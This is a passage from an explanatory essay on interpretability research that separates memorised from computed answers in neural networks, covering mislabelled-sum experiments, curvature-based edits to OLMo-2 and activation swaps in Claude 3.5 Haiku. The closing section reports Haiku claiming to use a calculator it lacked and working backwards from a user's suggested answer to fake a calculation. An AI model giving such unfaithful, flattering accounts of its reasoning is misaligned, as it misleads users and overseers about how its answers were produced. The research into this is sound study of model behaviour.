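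A late rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a network has formed a new circuit, even in small networks. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that combine facts follow the same reasoning path whether or not they have grokked. Grokking brought memorised facts into a circuit that already existed, with limited benefit for new facts. Some networks also showed the late rise without forming the circuit.

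### Memorising wrong answers on top of a rule

*Reason to Rote* examines networks that learned the rule first and memorised later, the reverse of the order in grokking. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the sums a random wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit, so the network could not get any of its digits by adding correctly.

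A second, eight-layer transformer learned facts about invented people and answered questions that combined two of those facts. If Drew is Adam's mentor and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. Drew is the bridge, the intermediate result that connects the two facts. In the main runs, 5% of the training questions had a random wrong person as the answer.

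Both networks first learned to apply the rule, even to mislabelled examples. By step 4,000, the addition network gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although those answers never appeared in its training data. After about step 5,000, it began to output the wrong labels instead. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and still got almost all new sums right.

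The network still computed correct answers that it no longer gave. For the mislabelled sums, the researchers used the logit lens at the equals sign to read the first digit of the answer. Just before the final layer, the lens showed the correct digit in about 50% of cases and the memorised digit in about 10%, which is no better than guessing. After the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. A network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, also trained from scratch, showed the same change from correct to memorised answers.

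When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of a mislabelled sum, the network completed the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly. So the memorised label mostly changed how the answer began. In the network that answered questions about people, a linear probe recovered the correct person for more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by chance.

These readings show that the correct result was present, but not that the memorised answer depended on it. To test this, the researchers removed the bridge by training a linear probe to identify Drew in the residual stream, deleting the directions it used, and repeating the process until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. Removing the bridge substantially lowered the probability of the memorised wrong answers, especially at layer 2, and lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions even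 more. If the network had simply stored a wrong name for the whole question, the memorised answer would not have depended on Drew.

Ablating attention heads gave a similar result. In the question-answering network, ablating the heads that collect Adam or either of the two relationships badly damaged correct answers to new questions but damaged memorised answers less. In the addition network, the heads that read each number's first digit mattered most for correct sums. The heads that read the second digits mattered about as much for memorised answers but had little effect on correct sums.

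The researchers conclude that the networks store a memorised answer across many parts of the input and the intermediate results, and don't look it up with one exact key. They reason that a lookup should fail whenever any part of its key is missing. This rules out only a strict lookup, because a network could also retrieve an entry when enough of the key matches. That kind of lookup would weaken gradually as the experimenter removed parts of the key.

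### A neuron that makes an exception

The network learned the rule before it memorised the labels, so the researchers could run the same mislabelled sum through an early checkpoint that still answered it correctly and through the final network, which gave the wrong label. They then patched activations from the early checkpoint into the final network, one neuron at a time, to find which changes produced the memorised answer.

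For 3536+4028, the correct answer is 7564, but the network had memorised 6108. The most influential neuron, which resembles one of the heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B, normally fires for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its overall pattern was much the same in both versions of the network, though noisier in the final one. On this sum, however, its activation had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. It therefore boosted answers in the 7,000s much less than usual, which helped 6108 overtake the correct answer.

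The researchers call this an outlier heuristic, a partial rule that holds for most inputs but makes an exception for a few. They found similar exceptions in the most influential neurons for other mislabelled sums. When they patched all the activations of a higher MLP layer at once, the memorised answers lost most of their support, while correct answers to new sums were hardly affected. In the lower layers, even patching in activations from a different mislabelled sum had little effect, so most of the exceptions seem to lie in the higher layers.

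The addition network made small changes to neurons that it already used for adding. A separate table would need neurons that fire for one stored sum and stay silent for the rest, and patching would mainly affect those. Some part of the network must still distinguish 3536+4028 from neighbouring sums, since it answers those correctly. The patching identifies the neurons whose activations change on that sum, but it doesn't explain how the weights before them produce the change for that sum and not its neighbours.

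### Why an active addition circuit isn't proof

The final network outputs 6108 for 3536+4028, although the correct sum is 7564. A researcher who examined the network without seeing this output would find evidence suggesting that it was about to give a computed answer. Attention heads would carry the digits to the equals sign, and most of the heuristic neurons would fire as they do for any other sum. The logit lens might well show a 7 as the first digit just before the final layer.

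The difference is visible here because the memorised labels are wrong. A memorised benchmark answer is usually correct, so it matches the result of any correct computation and the final layer has nothing to overwrite. Even when an addition circuit is active, the answer could be computed, memorised or a mixture of the two. Damage tests are ambiguous too, because removing Drew also harmed the memorised answers. An answer can therefore depend on a real intermediate result and still be memorised.

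These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for easy questions. Once a circuit reliably gives the correct answer, the loss on that question is small, so training does little to store the answer separately. A model is more likely to memorise answers to questions it can't reliably solve. It is uncertain how a language model would store those answers, because both networks in *Reason to Rote* were small and were trained on the same data hundreds of times, while a language model's training data may include a benchmark question only a few times among billions of other texts.

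The size of the damage may help to distinguish computed answers from memorised ones. Removing Drew harmed computed answers more, but the researchers could only see this because they had new questions whose answers the network must have computed. To make the same comparison in a language model, a researcher would need questions of similar difficulty that were certainly not in its training data.

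## Separating recited text from general skill in the weights

Verbatim recitation is the easiest kind of memorisation to confirm. If a network stored recited passages in separate weights, deleting those weights would show whether other abilities, such as arithmetic, also depend on them.

### Looking for the parts that recite

Researchers first tried to trace recitation to particular layers, heads or neurons, but doubts about this approach appeared early. Maini and colleagues asked in a 2023 paper whether memorisation can be localised, and Chang, Thomason and Jia asked in 2024 whether the methods for localising it work in language models.

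Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for recitation circuits in GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages from its training data and kept the 4,047 passages whose next 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then found where recitation begins by shortening each prompt until the model no longer followed the memorised text.

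They compared prompts to study how the model starts reciting and how it continues. For starting, one prompt stops after describing someone as a South Korean fencer, where the training text has a full stop but the model predicts "who". The matched prompt describes a sprinter, and the model predicts a full stop. Patching between the two identifies the connections that select the memorised token. For continuing, they used one prompt followed by either the memorised next token or the model's own choice.

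A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, accounted for most of the effect in the first comparison, and a circuit of 14 connections did so in the second. The larger circuit also controlled whether the model continued a recitation, since corrupting it cut accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to 12%. The smaller circuit was much less effective at controlling the start of a recitation.

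Stopping recitation was also easier than causing it. On computer code, corrupting the 14 connections lowered accuracy on memorised tokens from 77.6% to 10.2%. When the model had already departed from the memorised text, patching the same connections to bring it back raised accuracy only from 9.9% to 12.8%.

Both circuits failed when Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from matched prompts, as they had expected from such crude replacements. But in the second comparison, both matched prompts open with the same memorised sentence, so patching could miss anything the model has stored about that passage, because it may be active in both runs.

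An earlier study of the same model, by Stoehr and colleagues (2024), seems to conflict with these results. They found an attention head in an early layer that focuses on rare tokens and is crucial to recitation. Yet they had difficulty disrupting memorised passages, even when they targeted the 0.1% of weights that gradients linked most strongly to them. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit triggers recitation, while the text itself is spread through the model. This would explain both results, but it is still a hypothesis, and both studies used the same small model.

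### Why a narrow location is hard to find

Merullo and colleagues, in their 2025 study of loss curvature, likewise conclude that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed. One reason is that most of the words in a recited passage are easy to predict anyway. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, measured this by comparing a model with a reference model that had seen less of the same text. For each token $x_t$, they calculated

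$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before that token. If the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models can predict "is", so $\omega_t$ is close to zero there. Only the model that has seen the sentence can predict the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions held 30% to 89% of the total positive signal.

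Ablating components and measuring the damage to whole passages will therefore mostly identify components that handle ordinary language. Choosing high-signal tokens helps, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a single such token can also reflect legitimate learning.

Memorised items can also share weights with each other. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. Deleting the nine weight directions that mattered most for a single noise image lowered accuracy across the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on the training photographs stayed at 100%. This means the directions were specific to memorised noise but shared among noise images.

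*AI Engram*, a 2026 conference paper, claims in its summary that a single calculation can find the trace of a chosen memory in the weights of a billion-parameter language model, and that deleting that trace leaves the rest intact. But the summary describes erasing concepts, so the claim doesn't directly contradict the results on word-for-word passages.

Even when researchers correctly trace a fact to one layer, editing may work better at another, as Hase and colleagues (2023) warned in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Tracing finds activations that carry the fact in the intact model, whereas editing requires weights that can change the output with few side effects. A late layer can overwrite what an early one supplies, as when the addition network in *Reason to Rote* replaced correct sums with memorised labels. Breaking a trigger circuit could also stop a model from reciting a passage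 while leaving that passage in its weights.

### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues did not look for a component that recites. They sorted directions in the weights by how strongly the model's average loss depends on them. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. If the model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, moving its weights a distance $\delta$ along a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about

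$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\delta^2$$

Along a sharply curved direction, a small step does a lot of damage. Along a flat one, it does almost none.

Merullo and colleagues remove memorised text by deleting the directions in the weights along which the loss, averaged over many examples, is flattest. Earlier research had found high curvature around memorised examples, because a small change to the weights can break an exact memory. The two findings are consistent because the earlier studies measured the loss on one example instead of averaging it over many.

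Suppose a model has 1,000 training texts. One direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every text. Another helps the model recite a single text. It has a curvature of 100 for that text and no effect on the other 999.

| Direction | Curvature for the memorised text | Average curvature over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts | 1 | 1 |
| Used by one text | 100 | 100/1,000 = 0.1 |

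The second direction is a hundred times as sharp as the first for the memorised text, but ten times as flat on average across all texts. If each memorised text depends on its own direction, these directions all end up near the bottom of the ranking. But the average doesn't show what a direction does, because any direction that few texts use will look flat, whether it helps the model recite a poem or add two numbers.

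### How the edit works

Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical. A single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million weights, so a table of how every pair of weights jointly affects the loss has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an existing shortcut that needs only two small tables per weight matrix.

They first ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each MLP weight matrix $W$, they recorded the incoming activations $a$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss on the output side. They averaged the products of these values to get

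$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}], \qquad F_W \approx G \otimes A$$

where $F_W$ is the Fisher information matrix, a standard estimate of average curvature, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$.

K-FAC treats the sizes of activations and gradients as unrelated, which can make its estimates wrong. Suppose the squared activation $a^2$ is 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest, while the squared gradient $g^2$ is 1 on the texts where $a^2$ is 0 and 0 on the others. The true average of $a^2g^2$ is 0, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

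The next step splits each table into perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each with a number for its strength. Let $v_j$ be an input direction with strength $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ an output direction with strength $\lambda_i$. Each pair forms a piece of the matrix that reads $v_j$ and writes $u_i$, with estimated curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The whole matrix is the sum of these pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

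Finally, the researchers ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the highest-ranked ones until these made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. For example, if the output strengths are 3 and 1 and the input strengths are 4 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so keeping 60% of the curvature means keeping only the first piece.

In OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the researchers kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used known ones to choose the layers and the cut-off.

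### What OLMo-2 7B could no longer recite

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the model's training data that it could recite. They used half to choose the settings and tested the edit on the other half. A second test used 512 historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each.

For comparison, they applied BalancedSubnet, an existing method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the directions in a matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, without using the data.

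| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as the equivalent number of equally likely options. The K-FAC edit raised it from 19 to almost 23, so the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

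BalancedSubnet generalised poorly to the quotations, probably because it had learned to suppress particular passages. The edits based on K-FAC and SVD generalised much better, which suggests that many memorised passages depend on the same kind of weight direction. But SVD did about as well as K-FAC on this model without measuring curvature, so the table is weak evidence that the edits work because of curvature. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter version, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%.

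Exact recitation is also a strict criterion. If a match of at least three quarters counts as recitation, the K-FAC figures rise to 8.8% for training passages and 23.8% for quotations. The edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but it got stuck repeating "toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*.

Some of the missing text was also recoverable. Merullo and colleagues used a stress test from Huang and colleagues (2024) that shifts the position of the prompt within a passage. The longest exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens on average, still below the 35 and 36 tokens that Huang and colleagues reported for two older methods. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

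### The skills that went with it

The edited model kept some abilities almost completely and lost a large part of others.

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

These ranges cover selected benchmarks, and some other results were more extreme. Accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original score, and accuracy on counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

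In one GSM8K word problem, the edited model got only the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly found 80 and 160 and wrote the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160, but the original answered 260 and the edited model answered 220. Other outputs differed more between the two models, but this example suggests that an edit can damage a model's arithmetic and leave its plan for solving the problem intact.

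Among facts, the damage was greatest for the kinds that appear least often in text. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by frequency using data for an earlier OLMo model, so the order is approximate. Still, the pattern is consistent with the averaging argument, since a direction used for a rare kind of fact affects the loss on few texts.

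### Testing the method where the memorised answers are known

Random labels, like the wrong sums in *Reason to Rote*, allow a cleaner test. Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter image model with random labels on 10% of its training images, then applied the K-FAC edit to its first and last MLP blocks. After the edit, the model gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and classified 66.5% of them correctly, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently kept much of the general rule for the mislabelled images even though it had memorised wrong labels for them.

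Bernstein and colleagues ran an independent follow-up on small networks, for which they could calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly instead of using K-FAC. In the first layer of the classifier trained on noise images, the about 45 most curved directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images was still below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers restored more directions, so no cut-off could separate the two.

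The choice of data for measuring curvature also mattered. Bernstein and colleagues tested the edit on a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. It separated the true task from the wrong labels when they measured curvature across the network using only correctly labelled images. When they used a sample of all the training images, the separation disappeared across the network but persisted in some single layers. Language model researchers can't easily assemble text they know is free of memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues succeeded with ordinary training text, but they first searched for layers where the edit worked.

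Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at this as they memorised the rules in their training data. Deleting flat directions from the MLP block in the second layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but lowered performance on memorised ones. Making the same edit to any other component made the model worse at both.

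A simple linear model shows how such an edit can remove useful information. It has $d$ noise features, each with variance 1, alongside $r$ useful features, and learns from $n$ examples. A useful feature gets a direction clearly separate from the noise only if its variance is above

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

With 100 noise features and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with variance 2 stands out from the noise, but one with variance 1.2 mixes with it, so deleting the flat directions also removes part of that feature. When few labels were wrong, keeping every direction gave the best predictions.

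These experiments support the idea that flat directions can hold memorised content, but they do not repeat the OLMo experiment or test arithmetic. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change qualitatively in larger models.

### Does OLMo recall its sums?

The arithmetic result encouraged the view that language models recall sums from memory. In November 2025, Ars Technica reported the study under the headline *Researchers isolate memorization from problem-solving in AI neural networks*, which suggests a cleaner separation between the two than the experiments found. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, gave a misremembered shortcut as an example of a small error that could spoil a longer calculation.

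Some evidence supports this view. In the edited layers, two-digit sums activated the flat directions more strongly, relative to the curved ones, than ordinary text did. Merullo and colleagues say that the path arithmetic takes through the weights looks more like that of memorised passages. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, their explainer, compares this with people's use of memorised multiplication tables. But it also says that the model's "learnt rule" for sums seems to use some of the same parts as memorised sequences, which is a weaker claim than that the sums themselves are memorised.

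The paper leaves open whether the model memorised the problems or calculates them in narrowly used directions, and the curvature measurements can't distinguish the two. Suppose an adder has a curvature of 100 on texts that contain a sum and is inactive on all others. If one text in 1,000 contains a sum, the adder's average curvature is 0.1, the same as for the memorised text in the earlier example, so the edit would delete both. The edit could delete a small dedicated module, such as the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, for the same reason, although nobody has shown that OLMo-2 7B has one.

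The location of the edit may also have contributed to the loss in arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers, the MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer to a sum. If OLMo-2 7B works similarly, the edited layers, 23 to 25, are among those that produce the answer, and damaging them would hurt arithmetic whether the model recalls answers or computes them.

Deleting the image model's memorised labels let it give correct answers, because it still had a general rule for producing them. If OLMo had memorised many sums but also had a working adder outside the deleted directions, the edit should likewise have left most of its sums correct. The large drop in accuracy suggests that the edit damaged whatever normally produces the answers, which could be either a table of sums or an adder.

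BalancedSubnet's results also count against treating arithmetic and recitation as one ability. It cut recitation of training passages to 6.0%, but the model's GSM8K score fell only from 67.5% to 61.0%, whereas the score after the K-FAC edit was 44.7%. Its multi-step arithmetic score fell by just 2 points. The comparison is imperfect because BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact and may have blocked recitation without removing much of what the model had stored.

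Testing the edited model on common and rare sums of similar difficulty would be more informative. If OLMo looks up whole sums, the edit should reduce accuracy most on rare ones, as it did for rare facts. If the edit damages a shared adder instead, the errors should depend mainly on the digits involved, and should also appear in sums of long random numbers that the model could not have seen.

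## Testing whether an intermediate result produces the answer

If a model works out an answer in steps, changing an intermediate result should change the answer predictably. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can compute $y = g(f(x))$, where $x$ is Dallas, $f$ finds the state that contains a city and $g$ finds a state's capital. The intermediate result is $z = f(x)$, or Texas. An experimenter can replace $z$ with another state, $z'$, without changing the question. A two-step computation then gives $g(z')$, which is Sacramento if $z'$ is California. A model that had stored "Austin" as the answer to the whole question would still answer Austin.

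The swap is a stricter test than removing Texas. If the model uses the intermediate result, the swap should produce one particular wrong answer, which general damage is unlikely to do. Removal should only make the answer worse, and in *Reason to Rote* it harmed memorised answers too.

### From Texas to California

Before Lindsey and colleagues made this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they traced how the model arrives at Austin. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, the two groups raise Austin's score.

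The researchers had found these links in their imitation of Haiku, so they tested them in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features stayed much the same, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital. Suppressing the Dallas features is enough to make Haiku name a wrong capital, so a wrong capital after the swap would not by itself show that the model had used Texas. The answer has to be the capital of the state that was swapped in.

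To find the features for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered Sacramento. Some replacements that were not US states needed stronger activation, possibly because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

The trace contains a direct link from the Dallas features to the features for answering Austin, as well as the two-step path. Swapping the state leaves this shortcut in place, so the result depends on which path is stronger. Suppose the Texas step adds 4 to Austin's score and the shortcut adds 1. After the swap, Sacramento has 4 and Austin has 1, so the model answers Sacramento. If the Texas step added 2 and the shortcut 3, the model would still answer Austin after the swap. The swap can therefore fail when the model uses an intermediate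 step, and can succeed when the shortcut also contributes. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, so their results don't measure how much each path contributes in the unaltered model.

### How often models combine two facts

Shortcuts are a bigger problem for tests that only score answers. A model can name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands without identifying France, because "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" often appear together. Some questions contain their answer. One data set asks where the maker of the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters, and the answer is the city of Toyota. A fair test has to exclude questions that a model could answer from one entity alone.

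Researchers can test whether a model computes an answer by teaching it invented facts. For example, a model might learn during fine-tuning that an invented person comes from Texas, and then have to name the capital of that person's home state. No training text contains the combination, so the model can't have memorised the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way, without letting them write out any steps. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is strong evidence of computation, but failed to combine two invented facts. That failure is harder to interpret, because facts learned briefly in fine-tuning may be stored differently from those learned in pretraining.

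Another way is to combine real facts that rarely occur together. The post *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon, which few texts about Tesla are likely to mention. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
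|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |

According to the post, earlier models had limited success on such questions except when they memorised the answer or used a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 even did worse than the older Opus 4. Computation is the best explanation for most of Gemini's correct answers, but the scores don't show whether Tesla's age appears anywhere inside the model.

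Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for such intermediate results in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. They gave Llama 3 (3B) 18 kinds of two-step task, each with ten solved examples in the prompt. The model failed on 20% to 100% of the questions whose two steps it could do separately, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

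The researchers then applied the logit lens to questions that the 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly, and recorded the intermediate result's rank at each layer. The ranks differed greatly by type of question.

| Task | Example | Intermediate result in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word, in Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico | Visible in nearly every case |
| Birth year of a film's director | *Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | Absent in almost every case |
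| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1,022 → 2,044 | Anywhere from absent to clear |
| Birth year of a song's artist | "Heartbreak Hotel" → Elvis Presley → 1935 | Fewer than ten correct answers to examine |

In 82% of cases across the tasks with enough correct answers, the intermediate result either ranked first or second at some layer or never reached the top ten. Its visibility was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$ across tasks), so the model can reach correct answers both with and without a visible intermediate result.

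Khandelwal and Pavlick could partly predict which route the model would use. For each task they looked for a single vector $d$ that leads from the question to the answer:

$$u_y \approx e_x + d$$

Here $e_x$ is the average embedding of the input's tokens, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector for the answer's first token. Tasks that a single shift fitted better showed weaker traces of an intermediate result ($r^2 = 0.65$). This suggests that the model answers some two-step questions through a direct association between input and output, rather than by looking up a stored entry for each question or computing the answer in two steps.

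A missing trace could also mean that the intermediate result is stored in a form the logit lens can't read. A second reading method gave similar results, and Khandelwal and Pavlick report that interventions supported them. This evidence makes that explanation less likely for the task as a whole, though not for any single question.

### Does the copied state hold a step or the finished answer?

A swap can succeed for the wrong reason even if the question has no shortcut. The answer to the Oakland prompt is Sacramento. If the activation copied from that prompt contained "Sacramento" and not "California", the model would still answer the Dallas prompt with Sacramento, and the experimenter would mistake a finished answer for an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by activating only the features they had labelled as California, whereas an ordinary patch copies everything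 in the activation.

A better source prompt would ask for the *largest city* in the state containing Oakland, which is Los Angeles. If the copied activation has no effect, the Dallas prompt still gives Austin. If the activation carries the finished answer, the prompt gives Los Angeles. If the activation carries the state, which the model then combines with the request for a capital, the prompt gives Sacramento.

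He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this three-answer design on AFGW, a model with 6.9 million parameters whose internal routes they could list completely. They built it to test a theory of consciousness. Each prompt states who holds each of four objects and where each of four people is. One module reads only the list of holders, another reads only the list of places, and they can exchange information only through a shared message called the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model needs both lists, and the module that reads the places has to produce the answer.

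In the first prompt of one example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the source prompt, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers He and Wu took the message produced by the module that reads the holders in the source prompt and copied it into the model's run on the first prompt. The answer should be "room" if the message has no effect, "kitchen" if it carries the source prompt's answer, and "hospital" if it only identifies Bill and the other module looks up his location in the first prompt. Across four models and 2,048 such cases, the model gave the answer corresponding to "hospital" 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% without the copied message.

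Two further models show what an ordinary patch would have missed. In both, the module that reads the holders could also read the places, so it could compute the whole answer and send it. The models differed only in their training data. For one, He and Wu scrambled the places that the answering module received during training, which made that module's own list useless. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch, in which the source prompt's answer is also the combined answer, changed the output as predicted every time in both models.

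In the three-answer swap, the model trained on scrambled places gave the source prompt's answer in 511 of 512 cases, so its answering module was only passing on a finished result. The other model gave the combined answer in all 512 cases. Scrambling the places in only a quarter of the training examples made four more models mostly pass on finished answers.

Intermediate results and answers can also be close together in ordinary language models. Thavarasa and Sukumar used the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat". Changing the number from 7 to 3 changes both whether the condition is true and the answer, so they added source prompts with the rule reversed. In these prompts, a number above 5 still makes the condition true, but the answer is "cat". In Gemma-3-4B, copying the last token's state from such a prompt never changed "dog" to "cat" at layer 22, but did so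 99% of the time at layer 23. The state carries the condition at layer 22 and the answer at layer 23, but an experimenter using only the ordinary prompts would have seen the predicted change when patching either layer.

### The best score that memory alone allows

Some answers will be right by luck even after an ablation cuts off information that the model needs. He and Wu therefore compared each score with a memory-only reference, the expected score of the best possible predictor that sees only the question and the answering module's own list. "Memory" here means the facts in the prompt that this module can read, and not anything memorised in training. If $Q$ is the question, $B$ is the list and $y$ is the right answer, the reference is

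$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a P(y = a \mid Q, B)\Big]$$

Suppose four test cases share the question "Where is the football?" and the same list of places, but differ in who holds the football, so the right answers are room, room, kitchen and hospital. Without the workspace, the answering module has the same information in all four cases, so it gives the same answer each time. It can get at most two of the four right, by always answering "room".

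For the real test questions, the reference was 53% on one data set and 46% on the other. The four main models scored 98% with the workspace and 21% to 27% without it. A score above the reference without the workspace would have shown that the models were still getting information about the holders another way. Their scores were far below it, so they had not learned to make good guesses from the places alone, and they depended on the workspace more than the design required.

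The zeros used as replacement values could also lower the score by themselves. To check this, He and Wu compared three kinds of ablation on four models with less training. The table shows how many of 512 two-step questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Intact | Memory-only reference | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 332 | 271 | 117 | 115 | 114 |
| A2 | 332 | 271 | 120 | 120 | 108 |
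| B1 | 360 | 238 | 129 | 131 | 120 |
| B2 | 404 | 238 | 140 | 118 | 114 |

The choice of replacement message hardly mattered here, but it did for questions that need only one list, such as where Jeff is. Zeroing the message or using its average changed the score by between −14 and +17 answers, while substituting a message from a random other prompt lowered it by 8 to 76. The models didn't need the workspace for these questions, but the wrong message could still interfere with the answer.

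The difference between zero ablation and resampling was larger in two models with a second connection between the modules. He and Wu had trained these models with the workspace zeroed in half of the examples, so they had learned to cope with zeros. Zero ablation reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, which would suggest that the models barely used the workspace, but resampling reduced it by 96 and 84. Part of the loss from resampling may again be interference from the wrong message, so neither method measures the workspace's contribution cleanly. The three-answer swap was more informative. It changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size.

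The memory-only reference is hard to calculate for an ordinary language model. He and Wu could calculate it because they had generated all the facts and the workspace was the only route between the modules. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the relevant memory is in the weights, and nobody knows the best score a model could reach from stored associations alone. Tests with invented facts come closest to He and Wu's conditions, because the experimenter knows what the model has seen.

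### When the steps are written out

Models often write out their reasoning, including intermediate results, before they answer, but they may not have used the steps they wrote. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one example, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The trace shows it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps imply. In another, it had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the trace contains no sign of a calculation.

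In the third case, the prompt again required cos(23423), but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku would next have to multiply the cosine by 5. The trace shows that it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader might mistake 0.8 for an honest approximation.

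To test this account, the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", which moved the output away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer in the prompt, and the written steps consistently led to the new one. Unlike in the Dallas test, the intermediate result depended on the final answer, which is the reverse of what should happen in an honest calculation. In the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever answer the user suggested.

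The evidence that Haiku guessed in the second case is weaker, because it rests on finding no sign of a calculation. The trace covers only what the imitation of Haiku captures, and Lindsey and colleagues say they can't rule out a calculation that the imitation misses. Haiku might also have made an informed guess, since the cosine of a random angle tends to be close to 1 or −1. About 41% of angles have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8, compared with 20% if every value were equally likely.

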